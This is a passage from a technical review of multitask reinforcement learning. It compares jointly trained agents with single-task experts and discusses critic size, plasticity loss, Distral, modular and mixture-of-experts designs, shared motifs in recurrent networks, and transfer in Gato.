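| ResNet 50 | 41.1% | 53.5% |
| ResNet 101 (deeper) | 59.5% | 98.9% |

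Using the deeper network added 18 points with squared error and 45 with cross-entropy. Each change makes the other more valuable, so neither number alone measures the effect of size. The squared-error agent already had standardised rewards, and earlier work on single games had found little difference between the two losses. The advantage of cross-entropy therefore seems to come from learning many games at once, and not only from differences in reward scale. The main experiments used one training run per setting, which is too few to interpret small differences, but a gap of 39 points is large enough to take seriously.

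The recordings came from the first fifth of each DQN's training and averaged 51% of human level. The joint agent reached 77.8%, so it learnt to play better than the recordings it trained on. That comparison doesn't measure transfer, though, because it doesn't include experts trained with the same network, loss and recordings.

### Catching up with the experts

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* compares a joint agent that has a large critic with experts, which are agents trained on single tasks with the same method. The joint agent did at least as well as the experts on benchmarks that include humanoid robots, robot arms and 26 Atari games. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, it needed about half as many environment steps per task as the experts. It also matched the best single-task agents with a fortieth of the gradient updates.

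These results compare agents trained for the same number of steps per task, so the joint agent on 20 tasks saw 20 times as much data in total as any one expert. But a joint IMPALA agent did much worse than single-task experts on Atari under the same kind of comparison, so the results are still evidence that negative transfer is avoidable.

On a set of nine humanoid tasks, a joint agent with a separate output head for each task did worse than the single-task experts when the network was small and better above a certain size. A version with a *task embedding*, a short list of learned numbers that identifies the task, did better than separate heads at every size tested. Single-task agents stopped improving as the network grew past about 64 million weights, while the joint agent was still improving beyond 250 million. Perhaps nine tasks can use more weights than one, but the joint agent also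 had nine times as much data, which could have the same effect.

The paper's method combines a large regularised critic, a cross-entropy loss and task embeddings. To measure each component's contribution, the team trained an agent with every combination of the three and averaged how much each one added. The critic accounted for about 62% of the improvement. Its size doesn't explain all of this, because the new critic also adds normalisation and connections that skip layers. When the team enlarged an ordinary critic without these features, performance got worse.

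Gradient conflict became less frequent as the critic grew, and the paper suggests that large networks may not need methods such as PCGrad. But the frequency also fell in single-task agents, so the measurement must pick up more than disagreement between tasks. Since network size had little effect on conflict in Royer and colleagues' supervised experiments, larger networks may well reduce negative transfer without reducing gradient conflict.

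### Critics need more room than actors

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) asked whether special multitask architectures beat ordinary networks on Meta-World because of their design or because they have more weights. They took a plain SAC agent with three hidden layers and a separate action head per task, and widened its layers until it had about as many weights as each of three specialised designs. Over ten training runs, the plain agent matched or beat all three on both MT10 and MT50. Further widening helped, but by less and less, and a fourth layer brought no additional gain.

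They then varied the actor and critic separately on MT10, starting from an agent with 1,024 units in every layer of both. Cutting the actor to 400 or even 200 units per layer made little difference as long as the critic kept its full width. Cutting the critic while keeping the large actor lowered success substantially.

McLean and colleagues explain that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate returns for many tasks at once. This fits the distillation results, in which small networks held the policies easily. It also agrees with the evidence from Joshi and colleagues that training without a critic helps on MT50. But a larger critic may also be easier to train, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of greater capacity. Distilling the value functions of separately trained critics into one small critic would test more directly whether the values fit. The effect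 may not be specific to joint training, since earlier work found the same difference between actors and critics in single-task agents.

All the Meta-World tasks use the same arm and workspace and reward the agent at every step. A plain wide network may do less well on tasks that differ more from one another, and McLean and colleagues give Atari as an example of such tasks.

### More tasks and better features

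*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* compares agents trained on three, six or nine tasks from the humanoid benchmark, always scoring them on the same three. With network size fixed, training on more tasks raised those scores, most clearly in the largest networks. If the tasks were already competing for the network's weights, adding more should have lowered the scores. All the tasks used the same robot body, so the extra ones presumably helped the critic learn more about the same movements, and the result doesn't show that unrelated tasks would help.

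*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extended joint training to 200 tasks in ten groups, including walking robots, robot arms and versions of Atari games with continuous controls. Its agent, Newt, plans using a learned *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions. A written instruction specifies the task. Because rewards vary greatly across tasks, Newt uses cross-entropy losses for rewards and values, and compresses large values with a logarithm.

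Hansen and colleagues report that Newt outperformed several strong joint-training baselines. It had 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, recorded from single-task agents, which reduced the need to explore. Its success shows that joint training on this scale is feasible, but Newt combines demonstrations, planning and new losses, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the planning is necessary. Its agent, MR.Q, trains an encoder to predict the next state's features, the reward and whether the attempt will end. The actor and critic use those features without planning. On the 200 tasks, MR.Q was ahead of Newt during training, with a normalised score of 0.11 against 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished at a similar level. On the separate groups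 of tasks, MR.Q matched or beat Newt.

Prediction seems to help an agent use extra weights. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained PPO at four network sizes on two single-task problems, making a simulated animal run and a humanoid walk. Ordinary PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network and sometimes got worse. Adding the prediction losses improved its performance at every size. Each network learned only one task, so competition between tasks can't have caused the poor use of the larger networks.

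The evidence is weaker for the many-task agents. To test what the features contributed, the team removed the encoder and gave the actor and critic the raw observations and instruction. The number of independent dimensions needed to describe 95% of the variation in the features fell from 89 to 21 on one group of tasks and from 66 to 15 on another. This agent scored lower than MR.Q on three of four groups and about the same on the fourth, but it still matched or beat Newt on all four. Removing the encoder removes some of the network's layers as well as the prediction losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. MR.Q and Newt are also both joint agents, so comparing them doesn't measure the gap to experts.

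Joint agents have matched experts on several benchmarks, but none of these studies repeats IMPALA's comparison on all 57 Atari games with 200 million frames each. So it remains unclear whether a larger critic with a better loss would eliminate the deficit in that comparison.

### When earlier learning blocks later learning

A critic is especially likely to lose plasticity because the returns it has to predict change as the policy improves, so it must repeatedly unlearn old values. One possible symptom is a rise in *dormant* units, which output almost nothing whatever the input. In common networks, a unit that outputs exactly zero on every input contributes nothing to the network's output and passes back no gradient, so training can't adjust the weights leading into it.

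In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three Meta-World tasks one after another, for 3 million steps each: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object past a wall and closing a window. Starting from random weights, both SAC and PPO learnt the pushing task almost perfectly. After learning the sweeping task, both failed completely at the pushing task, although the network was the same size and all its weights were free to change.

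Forgetting can't explain this, because nothing required the agent to preserve the sweeping skill. A shortage of capacity can't explain it either, since the same network could learn the pushing task from scratch. General loss of plasticity doesn't fit very well, because the agents did much better on the window task that came next, which would be odd if their networks had stopped being able to learn.

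Ahn and colleagues also measured several supposed signs of lost plasticity while the agents tried to learn the pushing task. Many units were dormant and the features had become less varied, both consistent with lost plasticity. But the weights were still changing substantially, and a measure of the loss's curvature suggested that the network could still learn. Four published remedies, including one that resets dormant units, left success on the pushing task far below that of a fresh network. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the failure depends on which task came earlier, and they treat it as a form of negative transfer distinct from plasticity loss.

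To see how common the problem is, the researchers trained agents on pairs of tasks drawn from 24 that a fresh network could learn. They ran 780 experiments, covering 39 pairings with ten random seeds and two algorithms, PPO and SAC. The problem was generally worse with PPO. With SAC, tasks that involved pushing were often harder to learn after other tasks but did little to impair learning of the tasks that followed them. Sweeping tasks were harder to learn second and also made later tasks harder to learn, while tasks that involved sliding a plate rarely showed either effect. A single measure of a network's remaining plasticity would miss these differences.

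Their remedy is to give the actor and critic new random weights whenever a new task arrives. The agent then learns each task from scratch, which is how it reached near-perfect success on the pushing task. Resetting the weights also erases earlier skills, so a second actor stores them. After each task, this actor learns by distillation to copy the new expert while still matching the recorded action probabilities of earlier experts. On long sequences of Meta-World tasks, the method achieved higher success rates than recent continual learning methods, including ones combined with the plasticity remedies.

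Resetting may work partly because it changes what the agent tries. An actor that has learnt to sweep begins the pushing task with sweeping movements and may seldom reach the wall, whereas a random one has no such bias. The old weights would then do harm mainly by misdirecting exploration, even if the network could still learn from good data. Training the old network on recordings of successful pushing would show whether the problem is poor exploration or a reduced ability to learn.

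Joint training doesn't switch abruptly between tasks, but a similar effect could arise more gradually if an agent masters the easy tasks first and then has to learn the hard ones from weights that the easy ones have shaped. McLean and colleagues looked for dormant units in jointly trained agents and found fewer when the agents trained on more tasks. On MT10, wider networks had more dormant units, with the most at 4,096 units per layer. On MT50, even the large networks had almost none. Results on a set of 25 tasks fit the same trend.

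These results suggest that varied tasks keep more of the network in use, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that each added task leaves less room for the others. The MT50 agents also trained for five times as many steps in total, so variety may not be the only reason. Dormant units are at best a rough guide to performance, because on MT10 the wider networks succeeded more often even though more of their units went dormant.

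## Sharing part of an agent and separating the rest

Many designs lie between a jointly trained agent, which uses nearly all its weights for every task, and a set of experts, which have no weights in common. The simplest gives each task its own output head, with mixed results. Separate heads raised PPO's success on the 50 Meta-World tasks by about 11 points, but giving each Atari game its own late layers hardly helped Parisotto and colleagues' joint agent. Other designs share behaviour instead of weights, or learn during training which weights to use for each task. Researchers have also examined networks without any such design to see whether training divides them into parts anyway.

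### How Distral shares behaviour

Distral, the 2017 method of Teh and colleagues, trains a policy $\pi_i$ for each task and a shared policy $\pi_0$. A penalty keeps each task policy close to the shared policy, and training also fits the shared policy to the task policies. In the basic version, every policy has its own network, so one task's gradient can't directly change another task's policy. Policy Distillation and Actor-Mimic also copied several policies into one network, but only after those policies had finished learning, whereas Distral's shared policy guides the task policies while they are still learning.

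The penalty is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the task policy's action probabilities are from those of the shared policy:

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. If the task policy always takes an action that the shared policy takes half the time, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.7. If the shared policy takes that action only 1% of the time, the divergence is about 4.6.

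Distral maximises reward minus this penalty, plus a bonus for keeping the task policy random:

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left(R_i(S_t, A_t) - c_{\mathrm{KL}} \log\frac{\pi_i(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_0(A_t \mid S_t)} - c_{\mathrm{Ent}} \log \pi_i(A_t \mid S_t)\right)\right].$$

The average of $-\log \pi_i$ is the policy's *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The constants $c_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $c_{\mathrm{Ent}}$ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. It helps to replace them with $\alpha = c_{\mathrm{KL}}/(c_{\mathrm{KL}} + c_{\mathrm{Ent}})$ and $\beta = 1/(c_{\mathrm{KL}} + c_{\mathrm{Ent}})$, because the term for each step then becomes

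$$R_i + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \pi_0 - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i.$$

The best task policy for a given shared policy has a simple form. Take one state, and let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected return after action $a$, including later penalties and bonuses. The task policy should maximise

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid s)\left[Q_i(s,a) + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log \pi_0(a \mid s) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_i(a \mid s)\right],$$

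with probabilities that sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't help, and this requires the bracket to have the same value for every action. Call that value $V_i(s)$. Solving for $\pi_i$ gives

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, \exp\bigl(\beta\,[Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)]\bigr) = \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta A_i(s,a)},$$

where $A_i$ is a version of the advantage that includes the penalties and bonuses. Since the probabilities sum to one, $V_i(s) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)^{\alpha} e^{\beta Q_i(s,a)}$.

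The task policy therefore starts from the shared policy's action probabilities and shifts them toward the actions that bring more reward in its own task. Suppose the shared policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Taking square roots turns the odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1. If the two actions are estimated to be equally good in a task, the task policy goes left 75% of the time. If going right is better by enough to make the exponential factor 9, the odds become 1 to 3, and the task policy goes right 75% of the time.

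The shared policy enters the objective only through $\log \pi_0$, so improving it means making it more likely to choose the actions that the task policies take. If a table could store separate action probabilities for each state, the best shared policy would be the average of the task policies, weighted by how often each one visits that state. Teh and colleagues alternated between updating the task policies and updating the shared policy in their simplest experiment, and trained all the policies together in the harder ones.

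### Why the entropy bonus matters

The entropy bonus guards against an easy task ending exploration on a hard one, a danger Teh and colleagues warned of. The two update steps show how this can happen.

Suppose every episode consists of one choice between left and right. The easy task rewards left, enough to make the exponential factor 3. The hard task rewards right, but so rarely that the agent has not yet received the reward. Without the entropy bonus, $\alpha$ is 1. If the shared policy starts at 50% left, the easy task's policy moves to 75%, and the hard task's policy stays at 50% because it has no reward to learn from. The new shared policy is their average, 62.5%. After two more rounds the shared policy goes left 73% and then 81% of the time, and it continues toward 100%. The hard task's policy follows it each time, until it almost never goes right and so never finds its reward.

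With $\alpha = 0.5$, the process stops well short of that. The shared policy settles at choosing left 72% of the time, the easy task's policy at 83% and the hard task's policy at 62%. In the hard task, the agent still tries right 38% of the time, which is often enough to find a rare reward.

This problem can arise even with a single task. The shared policy copies the task policy, so the penalty falls to zero and nothing prevents the policy from settling on a single action in each state. The entropy bonus prevents that, but it also keeps the policy somewhat random after the agent has learnt what to do.

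### What Distral achieved

Teh and colleagues first tested Distral in the grid world with two rooms and a corridor. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and 0.5 for each collision with a wall, and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. Distral learnt faster than agents trained separately on each goal and ended with better policies. In the corridor, its shared policy learnt to keep the agent moving in the same direction. This helps the agent reach every goal in the other room, and it requires the policy to take the previous action as input as well as the agent's position.

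*Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (Le and Ta, 2023) later compared Distral with separate training on three other grid layouts. The table gives returns averaged over six runs.

| Layout | Separate training | Distral | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor that both tasks use | 1.5 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Maze with goals in different parts | −0.7 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
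| Two mazes with no connection | −7.6 | −4.6 | −2.2 |

Distral achieved the largest share of the possible improvement in the corridor, where the tasks have most in common. In the maze, it helped with one goal and made little difference to the other two. The averages varied between runs by more than the gap between the methods, so that result could be luck. The improvement in the unconnected mazes is more surprising, because each goal is out of reach from half the starting points. When an agent can't reach its goal, the best it can do is avoid walls, and that is probably the behavior the tasks shared.

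Teh and colleagues then tested Distral in DeepMind Lab, the three-dimensional environment that DMLab-30 also uses. They ran it with and without the entropy bonus, and with one or two *columns*. In the one-column version, each task policy is a complete network. In the two-column version, a task policy adds the shared network's outputs to those of its own network, which follows from taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi_i$. Every task can then immediately use what the shared policy learns, but the shared network again receives gradients from all the tasks' rewards.

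They compared these four versions with A3C, the actor-critic algorithm used as a baseline for IMPALA. They trained A3C in three ways: separately on each task, jointly with one policy, and with two columns but no KL penalty. They ran each algorithm 36 times, four times for each of nine combinations of settings. Training lasted 400 million frames per task on the maze and navigation tasks and 660 million on laser tag.

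| Task set | Maps | Best Distral versions | Comparison with A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mazes | One fixed map per task | Two columns | Faster learning and higher final scores than all three baselines |
| 4 navigation tasks | New map every episode | Two columns | Higher final scores than the baselines |
| 8 laser-tag tasks | Some fixed, some new | One column | Clearly better than joint A3C, no significant gain over separate A3C |

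Joint A3C learnt well in some maze runs, but in others it failed or got worse after learning at first. Teh and colleagues attribute this to interference between tasks. Two-column A3C was also unstable, even though it had the same architecture as two-column Distral, so Distral's stability seems to come from the KL penalty. More of Distral's 36 runs reached good scores, so a designer would need less luck or tuning to get a working agent.

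The laser-tag tasks differ most from one another. For example, only some require jumping. Separate A3C was the strongest baseline on these tasks, and Distral only matched it, so Distral avoided negative transfer but gained little positive transfer. The one-column versions did better, which Teh and colleagues explain by saying that each network can learn features for its own task.

These comparisons don't show that a single network can do all the tasks well. A one-column Distral agent for eight tasks has nine policy networks. The shared policy can act alone, and in the mazes it performed best when the agent had two columns. It also did better without the entropy bonus, probably because the bonus lets the task policies move further away from it. A designer who wants one network at the end therefore has to trade exploration during training against the quality of the shared policy.

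### When tasks need different behaviour

Distral assumes that all tasks have the same states and actions and share some behaviour worth learning. Atari games can meet the first condition if they all use the console's full set of 18 actions, but the same button throws a punch in Boxing and accelerates the car in Enduro, so an average of the two policies would be of little use in either game.

Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *QMP*, object that the KL penalty biases every task towards average behaviour, which does harm where tasks need different actions in the same state. Suppose three of four tasks go left in some state and the shared policy goes left 75% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives the fourth task starting odds of 1.7 to 1 against going right. A large advantage for going right easily outweighs these odds, but a small one does not. If the shared policy gives an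 action zero probability, no task can take it.

QMP uses other tasks' policies only to gather data. At each step, every task's policy proposes an action, and the current task's critic estimates the return of each one. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate and stores the result, and the current task's policy learns from this data as usual. A robot learning to open a drawer can therefore use the reaching movement from its drawer-closing policy and ignore the door policies, which would take it to the wrong object. QMP doesn't penalize a policy for differing from the others, so the policies can still choose different actions for different tasks.

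In a simple demonstration, an agent had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one. An ordinary SAC policy never got there, although its critic had learnt enough to identify better moves. The agent did better when it could also borrow moves from three fixed policies, and better still when one of them moved diagonally towards the goal. QMP also improved several existing multitask methods on robot-arm, walking and navigation tasks. However, it depends on the critic's value estimates, and joint critics are often the weak point of multitask agents. Zhang and colleagues reply that the agent tries the actions that the critic overrates, so new data correct the errors, as in ordinary SAC.

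### Letting the network choose its parts

Another approach divides one network into modules and trains a second network, the *router*, to choose which modules each task uses. *Not All Tasks Are Equally Difficult* (2023) distinguishes designs by where this choice happens. With separate heads, each task always uses its own head, so there is no choice to learn. A *mixture of experts* contains several complete sub-networks, also called experts though none trains on a single task, and the router decides how much each contributes. Layer-level routing makes a separate choice at every layer, so two tasks can use the same early modules and different late ones.

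Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, introduced a layer-level design in which the router assigns weights to all the connections between modules. If module $j$ in layer $l$ receives the input $g_j^l$ and has its own weight matrix $W_j^l$, the input to module $i$ in the next layer is

$$g_i^{l+1} = \sum_j \hat p_{ij}^{\,l}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_j^l g_j^l\bigr), \qquad \sum_j \hat p_{ij}^{\,l} = 1,$$

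where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The router computes the weights $\hat p_{ij}^{\,l}$ from the task label and the current observation, so they can change during an attempt.

This should reduce interference because $\hat p_{ij}^{\,l}$ multiplies the gradient as well as the output. If a task gives every connection from a module a weight of 0.01, data from that task hardly change the module, whatever the direction of the gradient. Tasks that rely on the same module can still interfere there. Yang and colleagues chose smooth weights because a router that must pick one module at a time is much harder to train by reward.

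They tested the design on versions of MT10 and MT50 with varying goal positions. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Design | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 42.6% | 28.3% |
| Shared network with separate heads | 67.4% | 34.2% |
| Mixture of four experts | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Router that picks one module per layer | 27.0% | 29.1% |
| Soft modularization, 2 layers of 2 modules | 71.8% | 60.4% |
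| Soft modularization, 4 layers of 4 modules | 68.4% | 61.0% |

Soft modularization had a modest lead over other joint agents on ten tasks and a very large one on fifty. Single-task agents still did better on MT10, averaging 78.5%, though they used more data and more weights in total. Network size didn't seem to explain the lead over other joint agents, since a plain network with 4.2 times as many weights reached 50.3% on MT50 with fixed goals, compared with 60.0% for soft modularization.

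The advantage has not held up well in later tests. In *Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Somerville Roberts and Di (2023) trained agents for a million steps per task, as Yang and colleagues had on MT50. Soft modularization reached 53.3% on MT10 and 15.4% on MT50, while a plain shared network reached 70.6% and 46.6%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the plain network had more than three times as many weights, but soft modularization had beaten much larger networks in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

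Changes to the benchmark may explain part of the disagreement. According to McLean and colleagues, the 2020 results used an earlier version of Meta-World's reward functions. When they restored those rewards, their own implementation reached 71.4% on MT10, almost exactly the published figure. Their implementation omitted the weighting of task losses that Yang and colleagues considered important, so the weighting evidently mattered less than the rewards.

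Somerville Roberts and Di propose a simpler division. All tasks share a main network, and each of its layers has a small extra layer for each task. The agent compresses the main network's activity to between 32 and 50 numbers, passes these through the current task's small layer, expands the result and adds it back. On MT50, this raised the success rate from 46.6% for the plain network to 61.0%, with only 14% more weights. On MT10 it made little difference, with 69.7% against the plain network's 70.6%. Small task-specific corrections thus seem to help when there are many tasks. Combining these layers with a more elaborate encoder gave the best result on MT10 but only 35.4% on MT50, so the benefit depends on the rest of the network.

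Mixtures of experts have improved a good deal since 2020. MOORE, a mixture designed to make its experts learn different features, reached 83.2% on MT10 and 72.0% on MT50 when McLean and colleagues reimplemented it. But a plain network that they widened did at least as well, so MOORE's success is poor evidence that dividing a network into experts prevents interference.

The more recent *Mixture-of-World Models* applies the idea to an agent that learns a model of its environment. It reports 74.5% success on the 50 Meta-World tasks after 300,000 steps per task, less than a sixth of the 2 million that McLean and colleagues used. The agent also learnt from camera images, while theirs received the exact positions of the objects. Adding experts improved the agent's Atari scores, and adding those that predict how a game will develop helped most. The paper attributes this to each expert having fewer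 tasks to handle. But extra experts also add weights, and separating the two explanations would require a comparison with one larger model of the same total size.

A router's weights show which tasks use similar parts of the network. In Yang and colleagues' trained agent, each task had its own pattern of routing weights, and the patterns for opening and closing a drawer were close together, as were those for opening and closing a window. Yang and colleagues interpret this as reuse of skills. But the router also receives the observation, and a drawer produces similar observations whether the robot has to open or close it, which could explain part of the similarity. Switching off a module and measuring which tasks get worse would be a better test of reuse.

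### Parts that form without a modular design

Neuroscientists have run that kind of test on small networks that their designers had not divided into modules. The networks are *recurrent*, meaning their units feed back into one another and can hold information over time. One had 256 units and learnt 20 tasks like those researchers give to monkeys, such as looking towards a light, looking away from it, or comparing two signals after a delay. An extra input, called the rule, specified which task to do.

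After training, the units had formed groups that were active in different sets of tasks. Silencing one group impaired performance on tasks that involve responding in the opposite direction, and silencing another impaired decisions based on one of the two kinds of signal. The groups corresponded to steps shared by several tasks, and most tasks used several groups. The network could also perform one task by combining the rules of other tasks. Given the rule for "respond in the opposite direction", plus the rule for a delayed response, minus the rule for an immediate one, it produced a delayed response in the opposite direction. A similar combination failed for tasks that involve matching two signals, so not every task broke down this way.

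In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) tried to explain why the damage was so selective. They trained similar networks on 15 tasks and looked for *fixed points*, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. A network can use fixed points as memory. For example, it can remember a direction by holding its activity at the matching point on a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a *dynamical motif*.

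Two of their tasks require the network to remember a direction, then respond either towards it or away from it. To see whether both tasks used the same ring, the team gradually changed the rule input from one task's rule to the other's and tracked the fixed points at 20 settings along the way. The ring moved a little but never broke up or jumped, which suggests that both tasks used one structure. The same test on a less similar pair of tasks showed a sudden jump, so those tasks appeared to use different structures. A jump is weaker evidence, because a different path between the two rules might have avoided it.

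The motifs explained why the damage was selective. Silencing the units that carry out delayed responses disrupted the fixed points for that step but barely changed those for perceiving the signal, and it impaired only tasks with a delayed response. When Driscoll and colleagues silenced the units for reversing a direction, tasks without a reversal were nearly unaffected.

The networks could also combine existing motifs to perform a task they had not practised. The team trained a network on 14 tasks, leaving out the one that combines a memory delay with a reversed response. They then froze all its weights and trained only a new rule input for the missing task, and the network learnt it. Earlier training on just two tasks, one with a reversal and one with a memory delay, worked nearly as well. Without earlier practice at reversing, learning was much slower or failed. *Natural language instructions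 induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons* describes similar groups of units in networks that receive written instructions, and those networks also learnt new tasks when only their input weights could change.

Tasks seem to share motifs even when a network has ample room for separate solutions. Driscoll and colleagues thought a small network might reuse motifs for lack of units, so they trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise. These networks still reused motifs, which complicates the idea that tasks compete for capacity. Driscoll and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the tasks consist of common steps, though the way gradient descent works may also contribute.

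But a few tasks, including two that require matching signals, had steps that no other task needed, and the networks developed separate motifs for those steps. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar split in 20 networks that each learnt five tasks about choosing between options. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth task, which presented the options one after another and so required the network to remember them, used an almost entirely separate pattern. Brains may also reuse patterns across tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded from monkeys that switched between three related tasks and found that the same patterns of neural activity carried information in more than one task.

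Such parts are easier to see with some types of unit than with others. The groups were clear in networks whose units can't have negative activity. In networks that allow negative activity, Driscoll and colleagues found similar groups, but each was spread over combinations of units, so a search that examines one unit at a time would miss them. Failing to find specialised units in an agent is therefore weak evidence that it has no specialised parts.

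### Evidence from agents trained by reward

Driscoll and colleagues used supervised learning to train their networks on short, closely related tasks. Agents that learn from reward could have a different internal structure, though there is some evidence that they also form shared representations. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that learning many tasks produced representations that carry over to new ones, under both supervised and reinforcement learning.

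There is less evidence about the internal parts of larger agents. McLean and colleagues suspect that in the large networks with many dormant units on MT10, the active units had specialized in particular tasks, but they didn't test this.

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes a more direct method for agents that learn to navigate to different goals. For each goal, the researchers identify the weights that the agent needs, set the others to zero and measure how much of the original return the remaining subnetwork achieves. Weights that appear in every subnetwork hold what the goals have in common. The researchers also examine how each subnetwork uses the inputs that identify the task, and whether it works for the other goals. Overlap between subnetworks would show that the agent reuses something across goals, but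 it could be a skill as basic as steering.

*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) looks for units that keep the same role as a robot learns one behaviour after another. To compare the policies fairly, the researchers gave them all the same observations and grouped units that were active together. The largest groups tended to be the most persistent, while others changed with the behaviour. The researchers interpret the persistent groups as a kind of "self". A more modest reading is that the robot's body stays the same across behaviours, so what the network has learnt about controlling it remains useful.

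All of this is evidence that networks reuse parts. A ring that stores a direction, or a group of units that controls a leg, can serve many tasks without being able to compute what to do in any of them. In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, the rule input selects a combination of such parts that together turn a signal into a response. No part of these networks searches for actions that would achieve a given goal, as unified competence would require. Their skills aren't completely separate either, because damage to one part impairs several tasks.

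The closest thing to a general procedure comes from an agent that learnt only Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this agent, which learnt from reward alone, with no built-in planning method and no training to predict how the game works. The researchers could read features for each square of the board from the agent's internal activity, and together these features form a plan of where the agent and the boxes will go. Many apparent mistakes in these plans looked like intermediate versions that the agent later replaced, which suggests that it was searching among alternatives.

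*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) sets out criteria for distinguishing planning of this kind from matching a familiar board to a stored response. The plan should cover several future steps and improve as the network continues to compute, and the agent should revise it when a route turns out to be blocked or worse than another. The plan should also grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several partial plans developing in parallel.

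Reward can therefore produce something like a search procedure that works across many situations. But the Sokoban agent always has the same goal, which is to put boxes on targets. Its planning features also describe movements on a grid, so they might be useless for laser tag or for opening a drawer. To establish unified competence, researchers would have to show that one agent uses the same search for different kinds of goals, for example by disrupting the search and checking whether performance falls on all of them.

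## Whether training on many domains helps with a new task

An agent with unified competence should have an advantage on goals it has never trained for. Scores on the training tasks measure how many tasks one network can handle at once, but not whether learning them helps it learn a new task faster. An agent might play 40 games as well as 40 experts and still learn the next game no faster than a network with random weights. An agent that falls short of the experts on all 40 might learn it in half the time. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore treats transfer to an unseen game as an additional test, and doesn't count success on a new quest in a familiar game as passing it.

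Researchers usually test this by *pretraining* a network on many tasks and then *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small amount of data from the new task. Let $P(n)$ be the score after fine-tuning on $n$ demonstrations, and $S(n)$ the score of an identical network trained from random weights on the same demonstrations. The benefit of pretraining is $P(n) - S(n)$.

A benefit from pretraining may come entirely from tasks in the new task's own domain, if the pretraining data includes them. A domain here is a family of tasks with similar observations and controls, such as the Atari games. To measure what the other domains add, researchers need to compare a network pretrained on all the domains with one pretrained only on the new task's domain. If the first scores $P_{\text{all}}(n)$ and the second scores $P_{\text{same}}(n)$, the other domains contributed $P_{\text{all}}(n)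 - P_{\text{same}}(n)$.

### How many tasks Gato could hold

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, made both comparisons with Gato, a DeepMind network trained on 596 control tasks as well as text and captioned images. Gato is a *transformer*, the type of network behind large language models, and has 1.18 billion weights. It treats all its data as sequences of tokens. Word fragments and button presses become whole numbers, images become rows of small patches, and each joint torque becomes one of 1,024 levels. For a sequence of tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

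$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_l m_l \log p(s_l \mid s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}),$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if token $l$ is text or an action and 0 if it is an observation. In a control task, Gato therefore learns to predict the recorded agent's next action from what has happened so far.

The recordings of simulated tasks came from strong reinforcement learning agents, and the team kept episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato itself learnt by imitation, not from reward, so like a distilled student it didn't have to explore, estimate values or cope with unequal returns. Its results are good evidence about whether very different tasks can share a representation, but only indirect evidence about interference in agents trained by reward.

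Gato scored more than halfway from random play to expert performance on over 450 of 604 tasks. It reached average human performance in 23 Atari games, though the single-game agents it had imitated still did better.

A network of Gato's size that learnt only from the 51 main Atari games beat the average human in 44 of them. In the other seven, the agents whose recorded play it learnt from were themselves below human level. Reed and colleagues take the gap between 44 games and Gato's 23 as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. They may be right, but the gap isn't necessarily due to Gato's size. Only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari, and about half of those came from 28 other Atari games. If both networks trained for equally long, the specialist saw about ten times as much play from the 51 games.

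A much smaller network, with 79 million weights, learnt all 50 Meta-World tasks from recordings of single-task experts and succeeded 96.6% of the time. This result is consistent with the earlier distillation results.

Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights. For the same amount of training data, the larger versions scored clearly higher across the full mixture. As with agents trained with reinforcement learning, this doesn't prove that the smaller networks lacked capacity.

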